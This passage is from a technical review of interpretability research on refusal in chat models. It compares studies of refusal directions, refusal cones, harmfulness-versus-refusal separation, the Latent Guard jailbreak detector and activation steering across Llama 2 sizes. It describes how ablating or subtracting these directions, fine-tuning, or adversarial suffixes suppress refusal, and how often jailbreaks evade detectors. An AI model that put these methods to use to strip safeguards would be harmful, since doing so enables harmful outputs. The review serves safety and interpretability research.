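Llama-3.2 1B shows that a direction can detect harmful prompts without controlling refusal as well as it detects them. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, from the same project, measures how well each layer's direction separates harmful from harmless prompts using Cohen's d, the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within a class. The best layer reaches 6.8, so the two classes would barely overlap if the scores were normally distributed.

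Overfitting can't easily explain a separation this large. With 2,048 coordinates and 1,000 prompts per class, random labels on spherical noise would give a Cohen's d of about √(2 × 2,048 / 1,000) = 2.0 on the prompts used to fit the direction. Yet removing the direction leaves most refusals intact. Removing a subspace built from several layers' directions raises compliance only to about 36%.

The replication concludes that refusal in Llama-3.2 1B occupies several dimensions. But refusal could instead be one-dimensional at every layer, with a direction that changes from layer to layer, in which case a single fixed direction would miss much of the signal. The directions from different layers are less alike in this model than in Qwen 1.8B, where they become nearly parallel in the later layers.

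With one direction ablated, Llama-3.2 1B sometimes answers requests about theft or evading the law but still refuses most of those about murder or explosives. The replication suggests that a second, deeper layer of safety behaviour blocks the worst requests. In a test of this explanation, fitting directions to more extreme prompts raised peak compliance only from 21% to 26.5%, which may be noise. Alternatively, extreme requests may produce a stronger refusal signal, so that enough of it remains after incomplete removal to trigger a refusal.

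An average of 21% is ambiguous because it could mean full compliance with 21 prompts or partial compliance with 42. Each figure is also the best of several attempts, so luck slightly inflates it. Neither problem could plausibly explain the difference between 21% and 90%.

The gap matters for Llorente-Saguer's refusal-removed models, whose refusal rates are unknown. If the makers of the Llama-3.2 1B variant removed only one direction, the model may still refuse many harmful requests. Its intact harmfulness signal would then be weaker evidence that the signal remains when refusal is lost.

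### Many directions with the same effect

Even where one direction is enough, others may work equally well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone, the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the b vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length one. They then sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them to see how often the model complied. All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions, although performance declined as dimensions were added.

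A simple model can have both a cone of refusal directions and control by a single direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 5. A harmful request is at (4, 4) and a harmless one at (0, 0). Ablating either coordinate reduces the harmful request's sum from 8 to 4, so the model complies. Adding 6 to either coordinate of the harmless request makes the model refuse. Any direction between the two axes also passes both tests, because refusal depends on only one number, the sum.

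Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter criterion. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still suppressed refusal when ablated, though each new one tended to work less well.

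Ablating these directions together in Gemma 2 2B worked better than ablating only one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the ordinary mean-difference direction. This is good evidence that the directions contribute different things, but weaker evidence for separate refusal mechanisms, since the two coordinates in the example are also independent of each other and both affect the same decision.

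The same study provides the only direct comparison of this structure across sizes. In Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the cones perform worse at every size as their dimension rises, but the decline is faster in the smaller models. Larger models thus appear to support more directions that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models are wider. The residual stream has 1,536 coordinates in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest.

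This is consistent with the replication's lack of a trend, because the replication measures how well one direction suppresses refusal, while the cones measure how many alternatives an optimiser can find. A wider model gives the optimiser more dimensions to search, so in a large model it might find additional directions that the model rarely uses.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether ordinary text could affect one of the independent directions by searching for adversarial suffixes that reduced its presence in the activations. The suffixes did so and bypassed refusal on 36% of prompts, about as often as ablating that direction. This shows that text can affect the direction, but because the search selected suffixes for suppressing it, the result doesn't show that the direction plays a large part in refusals of normal requests.

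The optimised directions also depend on the mean-difference direction behind the original claim. Wollschläger and colleagues used it to produce the example answers and refusals that guided their search. They acknowledge that using the same target replies for every direction may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

### Refusals that don't concern harm

A model may also refuse because someone has told it to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions it takes to control each kind of refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves up to t dimensions and then levels off, both when adding and when ablating directions. They count an intervention as successful only if the reply changes as intended and remains coherent.

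One dimension is enough for harmful requests in both models, as Arditi and colleagues found. Adding more helps little, and ablating three or five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B starts to make the replies incoherent.

Several ways of extracting a direction also work about equally well. All three methods tried were effective on Qwen2.5 3B. Two were effective on Llama-3.1 8B, but they may have found nearly the same direction. Clustering with a single cluster gives the mean difference itself. Singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the prompt differences have the largest total squared projection, which is close to their mean when the mean is large.

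Principal component analysis was the method that failed on Llama. It subtracts the average difference before finding the main direction of variation, so it discards the vector that the other methods use. Its success on Qwen is therefore the better evidence that a distinct direction can control refusal.

To test refusal in general contexts, the models were told to refuse every request, in some tests followed by an innocent question, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five dimensions did not control these refusals reliably. Ablation was ineffective on Llama in every setting tested. On Qwen, it changed refusals but also made the replies less coherent. The direction for safety refusals also did little to stop these general refusals.

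Adding the safety direction makes these models refuse harmless requests, so it is sufficient for refusal, but it is necessary only for some refusals. The name "refusal direction" is therefore slightly misleading. The direction may be part of how the models get from recognising harm to refusing, while an explicit instruction to refuse may work through a different mechanism. Later experiments examine harmfulness and refusal as separate directions.

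The conclusion that general refusal has a richer structure is less well supported. Wang, Miehling and colleagues extracted the safety directions from requests, before any reply, but the general directions from the end of finished replies. By then the model has refused or helped, and its activations may reflect the text it has written rather than a decision it is about to make. Directions taken just before the reply, with and without the instruction to refuse, would make a fairer comparison.

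*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions. It computes directions for eleven categories, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that lack essential details. The directions for safety and content policy tend to cluster together. Yet steering along any of the eleven produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features that control refusal, with other features affecting its style. Although adding any of the directions has a similar effect, ablating a single one leaves several components of refusal in place.

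### How the harmless prompts affect the direction

Arditi and colleagues took the mean difference between harmful instructions and ordinary harmless ones, but did not match the two sets by topic. The direction could therefore contain differences in topic, such as hacking versus cooking, as well as the difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Matching topics should give a purer refusal direction.

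Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, got the opposite result on Qwen3.5 2B. Before any intervention, the model refused all ten harmful test prompts. Directions computed against general harmless prompts eliminated all ten refusals at six layers, while directions computed against harmless prompts on the same topics never eliminated more than one.

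Petrov attributes the failure to the length of the average difference, which became about ten times shorter when topics were matched, supposedly leaving too little for the intervention to remove. But directional ablation, as defined earlier, uses a direction scaled to length one, so the original length should have no direct effect. Length would matter only if Petrov's intervention depended on it, or if the shorter difference was harder to estimate. For example, a sampling error of length 3, at right angles to the true difference, rotates the estimate by 17° if the true difference has length 10, but by 72° if it has length 1.

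Estimation error doesn't easily explain the result either. Petrov compared the directions with activation differences for 18 pairs of prompts, each with one request the model refused and one on the same topic that it answered. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the unmatched directions and 0.60 for one version of the matched ones. A direction that was mostly noise should have had a much lower similarity.

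Even if the finding holds more widely, part of the causal claim would stand, because removing the unmatched direction does stop refusal, however it was found. The interpretation would change, because the effective part of the direction might include the model's recognition of a dangerous subject. Matching topics would remove that part, and the direction would no longer work. The matched harmless prompts could also have partly activated the refusal signal, since they included topics such as penetration testing. Subtracting their average would then cancel some of the signal Petrov wanted to isolate.

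Matching prompts by topic doesn't generally prevent a direction from working. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, another part of the informal replication, uses 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ mainly in intent, such as causing an allergic reaction and safely feeding someone with allergies. The resulting direction gave a compliance score of up to 0.91. Petrov's model also mixes standard attention with a different, recurrent-style design, which may behave differently under ablation.

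The replication tried unrelated pairs too and got almost the same result, 0.896 compared with 0.894 at the same layer and strength. This is less informative than it appears if the experiment only shuffled the same prompts. The average of the paired differences is always the difference between the two class averages:

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ − sᵢ) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ − (1/n) Σ sᵢ

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the activations for the harmful and harmless prompts. Shuffling changes which prompts are subtracted from which but leaves the final direction untouched. Only a different set of harmless prompts can test the effect of topic.

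This test would be especially useful on Llama-3.2 1B, where the replication also used closely matched pairs. If a direction computed against ordinary instructions suppressed most refusals there, the low compliance score would be due to the choice of prompts rather than to refusal being more distributed.

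## Telling harmfulness apart from refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction fitted to the difference between the two kinds of request could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues has this ambiguity. Ablating it may stop a model from refusing either by removing the model's representation of harm or by preventing that representation from triggering a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues try to separate harmfulness from refusal in three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B).

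### Two places to read a request

Zhao and colleagues compare activations at the last token of the user's instruction, such as the question mark in "How do I pick a lock?", with those at the last token of the whole templated prompt, just before the reply begins. Activations at both positions can depend on the entire request, so their inputs differ only in the template markers between them.

When Zhao and colleagues delete the markers that follow the request, the refusal rate on AdvBench falls from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. This suggests that part of the refusal signal forms after the request ends. But the models still refuse most requests, so refusal doesn't depend entirely on the markers, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format.

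### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

A model's mistakes help separate harmfulness from refusal, because when it responds correctly, it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Llama 3, for example, refuses "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance. Models also answer some harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found many of these in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 classes of unsafe request.

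At each layer and token position, they average the activations of correctly refused harmful requests and of correctly answered harmless ones. They then score each mistaken case by which average it is closer to:

s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(answered harmless))

A positive score puts the request nearer the refused harmful group. The table shows where the mistakes fall on average.

| Request | Instruction's last token | Template's last token |
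|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Nearer refused harmful | Nearer answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer answered harmless | Nearer refused harmful |

The models' representations group by whether the instruction is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model is about to refuse at the end of the template. This holds in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appears only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but the instruction's last token was the only one where harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

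Wording could explain some of this. The answered harmless group includes XSTest questions as well as Alpaca instructions, so a wrongly refused XSTest question is worded like other questions in that group. The harmful requests that models answered are better evidence, because many come from Sorry-Bench, while the refused harmful group comes from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Wording also can't easily explain why the same requests move from one group to the other a few tokens later.

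A model may still represent wrongly refused requests as slightly harmful. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that harmless requests a model refuses score higher on harm recognition than harmless requests it answers. The refused requests can still be closer to the harmless group than to the harmful one. For example, if answered harmless requests average −2 and harmful requests average 2, a refused harmless request at −0.5 is nearer the harmless group but well above its average. Some wrong refusals could therefore start with a mild overestimate of harm.

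### Steering ordinary requests

The mean difference gives a harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests makes the model refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction causes far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. These results are consistent with the idea that recognising harm contributes to refusal but isn't always enough to trigger it.

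In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, an angle of 84°. This is weak evidence that they represent different things, because activations at different tokens serve different purposes, and that alone could make the directions diverge. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token has a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction taken at a later token, but 0.98 with one taken at the same token, using an overlapping set of prompts. Similarity also varies by layer, and *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

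It would help to compare the directions for an unrelated property, such as the language of the request, as a control. If those also differed by about 84° between the two positions, the angle would not be evidence of anything specific to harm and refusal.

### The reply inversion task

Steering along either direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should produce opposite replies. For example, they give the model a prompt in which a user wants to kill the lights in a room, ask "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model should reply "No" because the request is harmless.

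Suppose that steering makes the request register as harmful. The reply should change to "Certainly". If steering only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the reply should stay "No", since "No" is also a natural way to turn someone down. We can measure the balance between the two replies by

D = log [P("Certainly") / P("No")]

which registering harm should raise and an inclination to refuse should lower. If the two directions were just two readings of one signal, adding either of them should move D the same way.

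The table summarises the results on Qwen2.

| Request | Steering | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

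The same pattern appears in Llama 3 with a different question, and also with two other wordings. When Zhao and colleagues take the direction from neighbouring tokens instead, it changes fewer replies in both models.

Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request is the least informative of these tests, because the reply was already "No" and would stay "No" even if the direction had no effect. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it would make a harmless request seem even safer, and the reply would still be "No". The reply changed to "Certainly", which suggests that the direction instead influences whether the model uses the words of a refusal.

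### A judgement of harm or something easier

Zhao and colleagues add the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they add the refusal direction to every token, including the template markers, because it has almost no effect when confined to the request. The harmfulness direction works well there, which is evidence that the two directions differ. This doesn't show that they push replies in opposite ways, because the comparison varies the tokens as well as the direction. Testing that would require adding both directions at the same tokens.

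Every version of the question also uses "Certainly" as the answer for harmful requests, so a direction that only made the model more agreeable would pass the test. This explanation seems unlikely, because the same direction makes Llama 3 refuse ordinary requests. An experimenter could easily check by asking whether the request is safe, with "Certainly" for safe and "No" for harmful. If the direction represents harm, adding it should now produce "No".

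The effect of topic is harder to rule out, because the requests used to find the harmfulness direction aren't matched by topic. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues has the same weakness. Adding the harmfulness direction could make a request about lights resemble text about weapons, and the model could then say "Certainly" because weapons are associated with harm, without having to work out what the user could do with the answer. I think the task shows that the direction affects replies to a question about harm, but not that the model has weighed the consequences of a request.

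The effect is also less dependable than the original results suggest. Reblitz-Richardson reran the task on newer models, and adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test that matched the length of the steering vectors and included random directions for comparison. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". This leaves only the Qwen result as evidence of a causal effect.

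### Training a model to comply

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, training should be able to remove refusal and leave the harmfulness signal alone. Zhao and colleagues get a model to answer harmful requests by subtracting the refusal direction while it runs, then fine-tune the model on 50 to 400 of these requests and answers. The fine-tuned model accepts harmful requests that it didn't see in training, but its average harmfulness score at the instruction's last token barely changes.

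A second result from the same experiment complicates a clean division between the two tokens. After fine-tuning, the model accepts both the harmless requests and the harmful ones it used to refuse. The two groups still have different activations at the template's last token, although they should look alike there if that token encoded only the coming decision. Adding the difference between their average activations to harmless requests still makes the model refuse, although the effect weakens slightly with more training examples. So either that token also carries some information about harm, or a refusal signal is still present but no longer affects the reply.

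The score may not stay stable under other kinds of fine-tuning. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on harmful examples shifted probe scores so far that many fixed thresholds stopped working.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turn the harmfulness score into a detector that they call Latent Guard. It averages the score over all L layers at the instruction's last token,

Δ = (1/L) Σ [cos(h(ℓ), μ(harmful, ℓ)) − cos(h(ℓ), μ(harmless, ℓ))]

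and flags the request if Δ is positive. The averages come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

They compare it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. Three groups of these requests are successful jailbreaks, which use optimised suffixes, persuasive rewriting or elaborate prompt templates. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classifies correctly.

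| Chat model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Prompt template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
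| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard does better in eleven of the fifteen comparisons and ties in one. Its largest advantage is on persuasion, but it still misses 25% to 58% of those requests. Persuasive rewriting sometimes lowers the harmfulness score. The other two kinds of jailbreak mostly lower the refusal score, and in some cases the harmfulness score stays high, so a detector that uses it can still flag the request.

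The harmless column makes Latent Guard look better than it is, because both the column and Latent Guard's own harmless examples include questions from XSTest. The examples include ones the model answered, and the column contains ones it refused. Latent Guard does much worse on text from new sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, its average accuracy over safe and unsafe inputs is 54% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for Llama Guard 3. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version catches only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category.

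Adding about 50 harmful examples from the relevant category raises the Qwen2 figures to between 83% and 95%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how this affects false alarms on that dataset, so the gain could come partly from flagging more inputs of every kind. The Llama 2 version catches 80% to 94% without such examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly. But this version also flags 65% of the safe inputs in ToxicChat, so a badly placed threshold would explain its high catch rate at least as well.

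### Several kinds of harm

Latent Guard's trouble with new categories suggests that a single average may not cover all harm. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the 11 categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the direction for the hate, harassment and violence category has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for the other categories. The refusal directions are more alike, and the same average for them is 0.89.

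The directions for different categories of harm also differ in their effects. When the inversion task uses requests about hate and violence, subtracting that category's own direction at the best layer gets Qwen2 to say "No" to all of them. Subtracting the adult content direction works just as well, but the political campaigning direction gets a "No" to only 32% of the requests, and the average direction over all categories to 52%. A monitor or intervention built on one general direction could therefore work well for some harms and poorly for others.

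Some of the variation must come from differences in topic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout to tell ten categories of harmful prompt apart. Its average AUROC was 0.94 at the best layer but already 0.90 after the first layer, so most of what distinguishes the categories is probably vocabulary.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) control for topic more carefully by matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar form, such as plans for an indoor cannabis farm and an indoor tomato farm. They compute a general harm vector and a vector for each category, then remove the general direction from each category vector, as in directional ablation. The remainder is specific to the category and perpendicular to general harm at that layer. They add this remainder to harmless requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and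 Qwen2.5 7B, both in the inversion task and in an ordinary prompt.

In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raises the share of "Certainly" replies to the harm question by 60.6 percentage points but makes the model refuse only 1.0% of ordinary requests. The remainder for illegal activity raises "Certainly" replies by only 5.1 points but makes the model refuse 7.1% of ordinary requests. If refusal followed the answer to the harm question, the hate remainder would cause more refusals than the illegal activity one. I find this better evidence of separation than the original experiment, because a single vector greatly changes the answer to the harm question while barely affecting refusal. However, categories that raise "Certainly" more also tend to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

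This conclusion has two limits. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their vectors may contain an early trace of refusal. Also, the remainder starts out perpendicular to general harm, but adding it usually makes activations in later layers more similar to the general harm vector, because directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still contribute to the same computation later.

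Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divide harm more finely, with one linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. In Llama, a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weight vectors at all but one layer. This seems to contradict the variety that Zhao and colleagues found. If n directions have equal length and every pair has cosine c, the leading direction accounts for

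(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

of their combined squared length. Eleven directions with c = 0.6 give 64%, whereas 95% for 55 directions requires a cosine of about 0.95. The probes are therefore much more alike than Zhao and colleagues' category directions.

One reason to be cautious about this near-uniformity is that all the probes use Alpaca prompts as the harmless class. If a probe's weights roughly follow the difference between class averages, then

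w(k) ≈ [μ(all CatQA) − μ(Alpaca)] + [μ(k) − μ(all CatQA)]

for subcategory k. The first bracket is the same for every probe, and it contains any difference in style between CatQA and Alpaca as well as any general harm. Zhao and colleagues' directions also share a harmless baseline, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, but it does mean that a common direction needn't be a common representation of harm.

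The probes also generalise poorly. Shah and colleagues fit each one to only 10 harmful prompts, and average accuracy falls from 90% on held-out CatQA and Alpaca data to 65% on HarmBench and a set of maths problems. The probes score the word "weapon" at 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives. Clustering the 55 weight vectors by similarity produces groups that match CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance. One of those categories, which covers personal financial advice and includes tax planning, is not clearly about harm.

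Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the Llama activations, and new probes still reached 87% accuracy, so the information isn't confined to one direction per subcategory. Ablating all 55 directions while the model ran only changed the share of safe replies to JailbreakBench requests from 89% to 91%. That share should have dropped if refusal depended on these directions. But the ablation affected only attention outputs at five layers, and the model could carry the information elsewhere.

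### Whether the separation holds in smaller models

All the inversion results come from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not extend to larger models. The results may not extend to models below 7 billion parameters either.

Evidence from smaller models supports parts of the account. Weng and colleagues compare 18 pairs of base and instruct models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measure how strongly each layer's update favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant reply. After post-training, harmfulness is no easier to detect overall, but MLPs favour refusal words for harmful prompts more strongly in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the layers accounts for 64% of this preference in the median instruct model, compared with 23% in the median base model. Changing the attention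 outputs in earlier layers also shifts the model towards or away from refusal, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their normal values undoes much of that shift. Recognition of harm in one part of the network therefore seems to feed refusal in another, though a detector's score isn't the same as the model's answer to a question about harm.

The refusal direction affects refusal even in a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that subtracting it in Qwen3.5 0.8B removed 92% of the rise in refusal caused by some inserted text. But one direction may not capture the whole decision to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied replies whose opening words an attacker had supplied, and found that a full linear probe predicted refusal better than any single direction did in Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

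Running the inversion task on the models in Llorente-Saguer's survey would take care. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the wording to each model because even their models sometimes ignored the question and answered the embedded request. A model with half a billion parameters might do this most of the time. An experimenter could avoid relying on the written reply by measuring D where the reply begins, after checking that D separates harmful from harmless requests without steering. If that check failed, the experiment couldn't distinguish a small model that lacks a separate harmfulness direction from one that can't follow the question. Half the questions should ask whether the request is safe, and random directions of the same length should serve as a control.

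## Steering refusal in Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

A direction that controls refusal in a small chat model may not control it equally well in a larger one. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* by steering the three chat models in Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, and concluded that larger models are harder to steer. An ICML workshop accepted their short paper in 2025.

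### How the experiment works

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had introduced the method on the two smaller models. It uses multiple-choice questions, such as a request for help stealing money in which one option declines and the other offers tips. The model reads each question twice, once followed by the letter of the refusing option and once by the letter of the complying one. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the two activations at the last token:

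v = (1/n) Σ [h(question + refusing letter) − h(question + complying letter)]

Both readings contain the same question, so its topic largely cancels out. The mean difference between harmful and harmless requests doesn't have this advantage.

Ali and colleagues add or subtract v at every token in one layer and measure the change in the share of test questions the model refuses. They repeat this for every layer and take the largest change as the model's peak effect.

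The peak effect of steering shrinks as the models grow. It occurs about 40% of the way through the layers, which is roughly layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, 16 of 40 in the 13B model and 32 of 80 in the 70B model. At all three sizes, subtracting the steering vector changes more answers than adding it.

The depth agrees with the earlier results of Panickssery and colleagues, but it does not hold for all models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied the same method to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were at 0.35 to 0.52 of the depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but at 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. Someone who steered Qwen2.5 at 0.4 could wrongly conclude that the model resists steering, when the problem is the choice of layer.

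### Three points and three constants

Ali and colleagues fit this curve to the peak effects:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. More than 90% of the decline therefore occurs between 7 and 13 billion, and the fivefold increase to 70 billion barely changes the effect. Panickssery and colleagues tested on 50 questions. In a test of that size, the drop from 7 to 13 billion would equal about six answers, and the drop from 13 to 70 billion half an answer.

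A curve of the form a + b·e^(−cx) has three free constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three falling values, as long as the first drop isn't very small compared with the second. The good fit to three models is therefore not evidence for the curve's shape, and testing that would have required data from a fourth model.

The curve also fails for small models. At 1 billion parameters it gives a change of 1.66, but a share can't change by more than 1. The curve exceeds that limit for every model below about 2.3 billion parameters, which includes all twelve models in Llorente-Saguer's main survey.

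Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. If the vector is added 40% of the way through the layers, about 19 layers follow it in the 7-billion-parameter model, 24 in the 13-billion model and 48 in the 70-billion model. By this explanation, the steering effect should weaken mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but it barely changes over that range.

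### How much room is left

A model that already refuses nearly everything can't refuse much more. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3 4B already abstained on every prompt of one kind, so adding a vector could not raise the rate. Ali and colleagues similarly attribute the asymmetry between adding and subtracting to safety training, which has already pushed the chat models towards refusal.

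The results of Panickssery and colleagues allow a rough check. The table gives the average probability of the refusing option.

| Llama 2 chat model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 13B | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector has about twice the effect of adding it (0.32 against 0.15). Much of this asymmetry arises because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. Log-odds, log [p/(1 − p)], allow for this limit, and on that scale the shifts are closer, at 1.37 for subtracting and 1.04 for adding. This comparison is approximate because it is calculated from averages.

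The difference in starting points accounts for little of the decline with size. If steering shifted the log-odds by as much in the 13-billion model as in the 7-billion model, the larger model's starting point of 0.78 would give changes of −0.31 and +0.13. The actual changes are −0.22 and +0.08. These results suggest that steering does weaken between the two sizes, but by less than the fitted curve, which falls by more than half. Panickssery and colleagues steered both models at layer 13, slightly before the larger model's best layer, so their figures may exaggerate the weakening.

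### The length of the vector

Adding a vector of a given length has less effect when the activations are longer. Suppose a small model's activation for a harmful request is (8, 6), with length 10, and the second coordinate drives refusal. A larger model represents the same request as (32, 24), with length 40. Subtracting (0, 6) changes the small model's activation to (8, 0), which leaves nothing to drive refusal. The same subtraction changes the larger model's activation to (32, 18). The larger model's layers normalise activations before using them, so a coordinate's size relative to the activation's length matters more than its raw value. For the refusal coordinate, that ratio has fallen only from 60% to 49%.

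Raj therefore reports the strength of steering relative to the activations:

η = (length of the added vector) / (average length of the activations)

In the example, η is 0.6 in the small model and 0.15 in the larger one. Raising η to 0.6 in the larger model would require a vector of length 24.

Ali and colleagues do not scale their vectors this way. Each vector's length comes from the differences within its own model, so it may grow with the activations, but not necessarily as fast. They leave stronger vectors to future work.

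Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested a range of steering strengths on Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ali, who led the Llama 2 study, also worked on this one. The intended behaviour peaked at a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one, and the peak was equally high in both. Researchers who tested only strength 1 could have concluded that the larger model was harder to steer, when it only needed a higher strength.

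The test covered behaviours including honesty and power-seeking but not refusal, so the result may not apply to refusal. If it did, the same steering strength would have about a third as much effect in the larger model, reducing 0.21 to 0.07. That is close to the fitted value for Llama 2 70B, but most of the drop would have to occur by 13 billion parameters.

Stronger vectors may also do more damage. Hao and colleagues found that the larger model's text stayed coherent at higher strengths. But at strength 2, the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 8% with vectors from 89 examples, while the smaller model's did not.

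*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) steers models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters towards declining factual questions they would otherwise get wrong. Even among these small models, the steering strengths that worked differed by about a factor of ten, partly because the models' activations differ in size.

### Choosing a letter and refusing in text

The Llama 2 study measures which option a model picks, and this can change even when what the model writes does not. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 score free-text answers from the 7-billion-parameter model for refusal, from 0 to 10. The average was 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 with it added. The same steering strengths had moved the multiple-choice probability from 0.42 to 0.89.

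Raj found a similar gap, although subtracting the vector did reduce free-text refusal. On a scale from 0 to 4, refusal averaged 2.62 across the four models without steering and 2.25 with the vector subtracted. Adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Raj used only steering strengths that caused little loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks, so stronger steering might have had a larger effect.

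A steering vector computed at an answer letter may partly represent choosing the refusing option, which a model doesn't do when it writes its own reply. The decline in Llama 2 could therefore be limited to steering multiple-choice answers, with no equivalent change in steering ordinary refusals.

### Adding a vector and removing a direction

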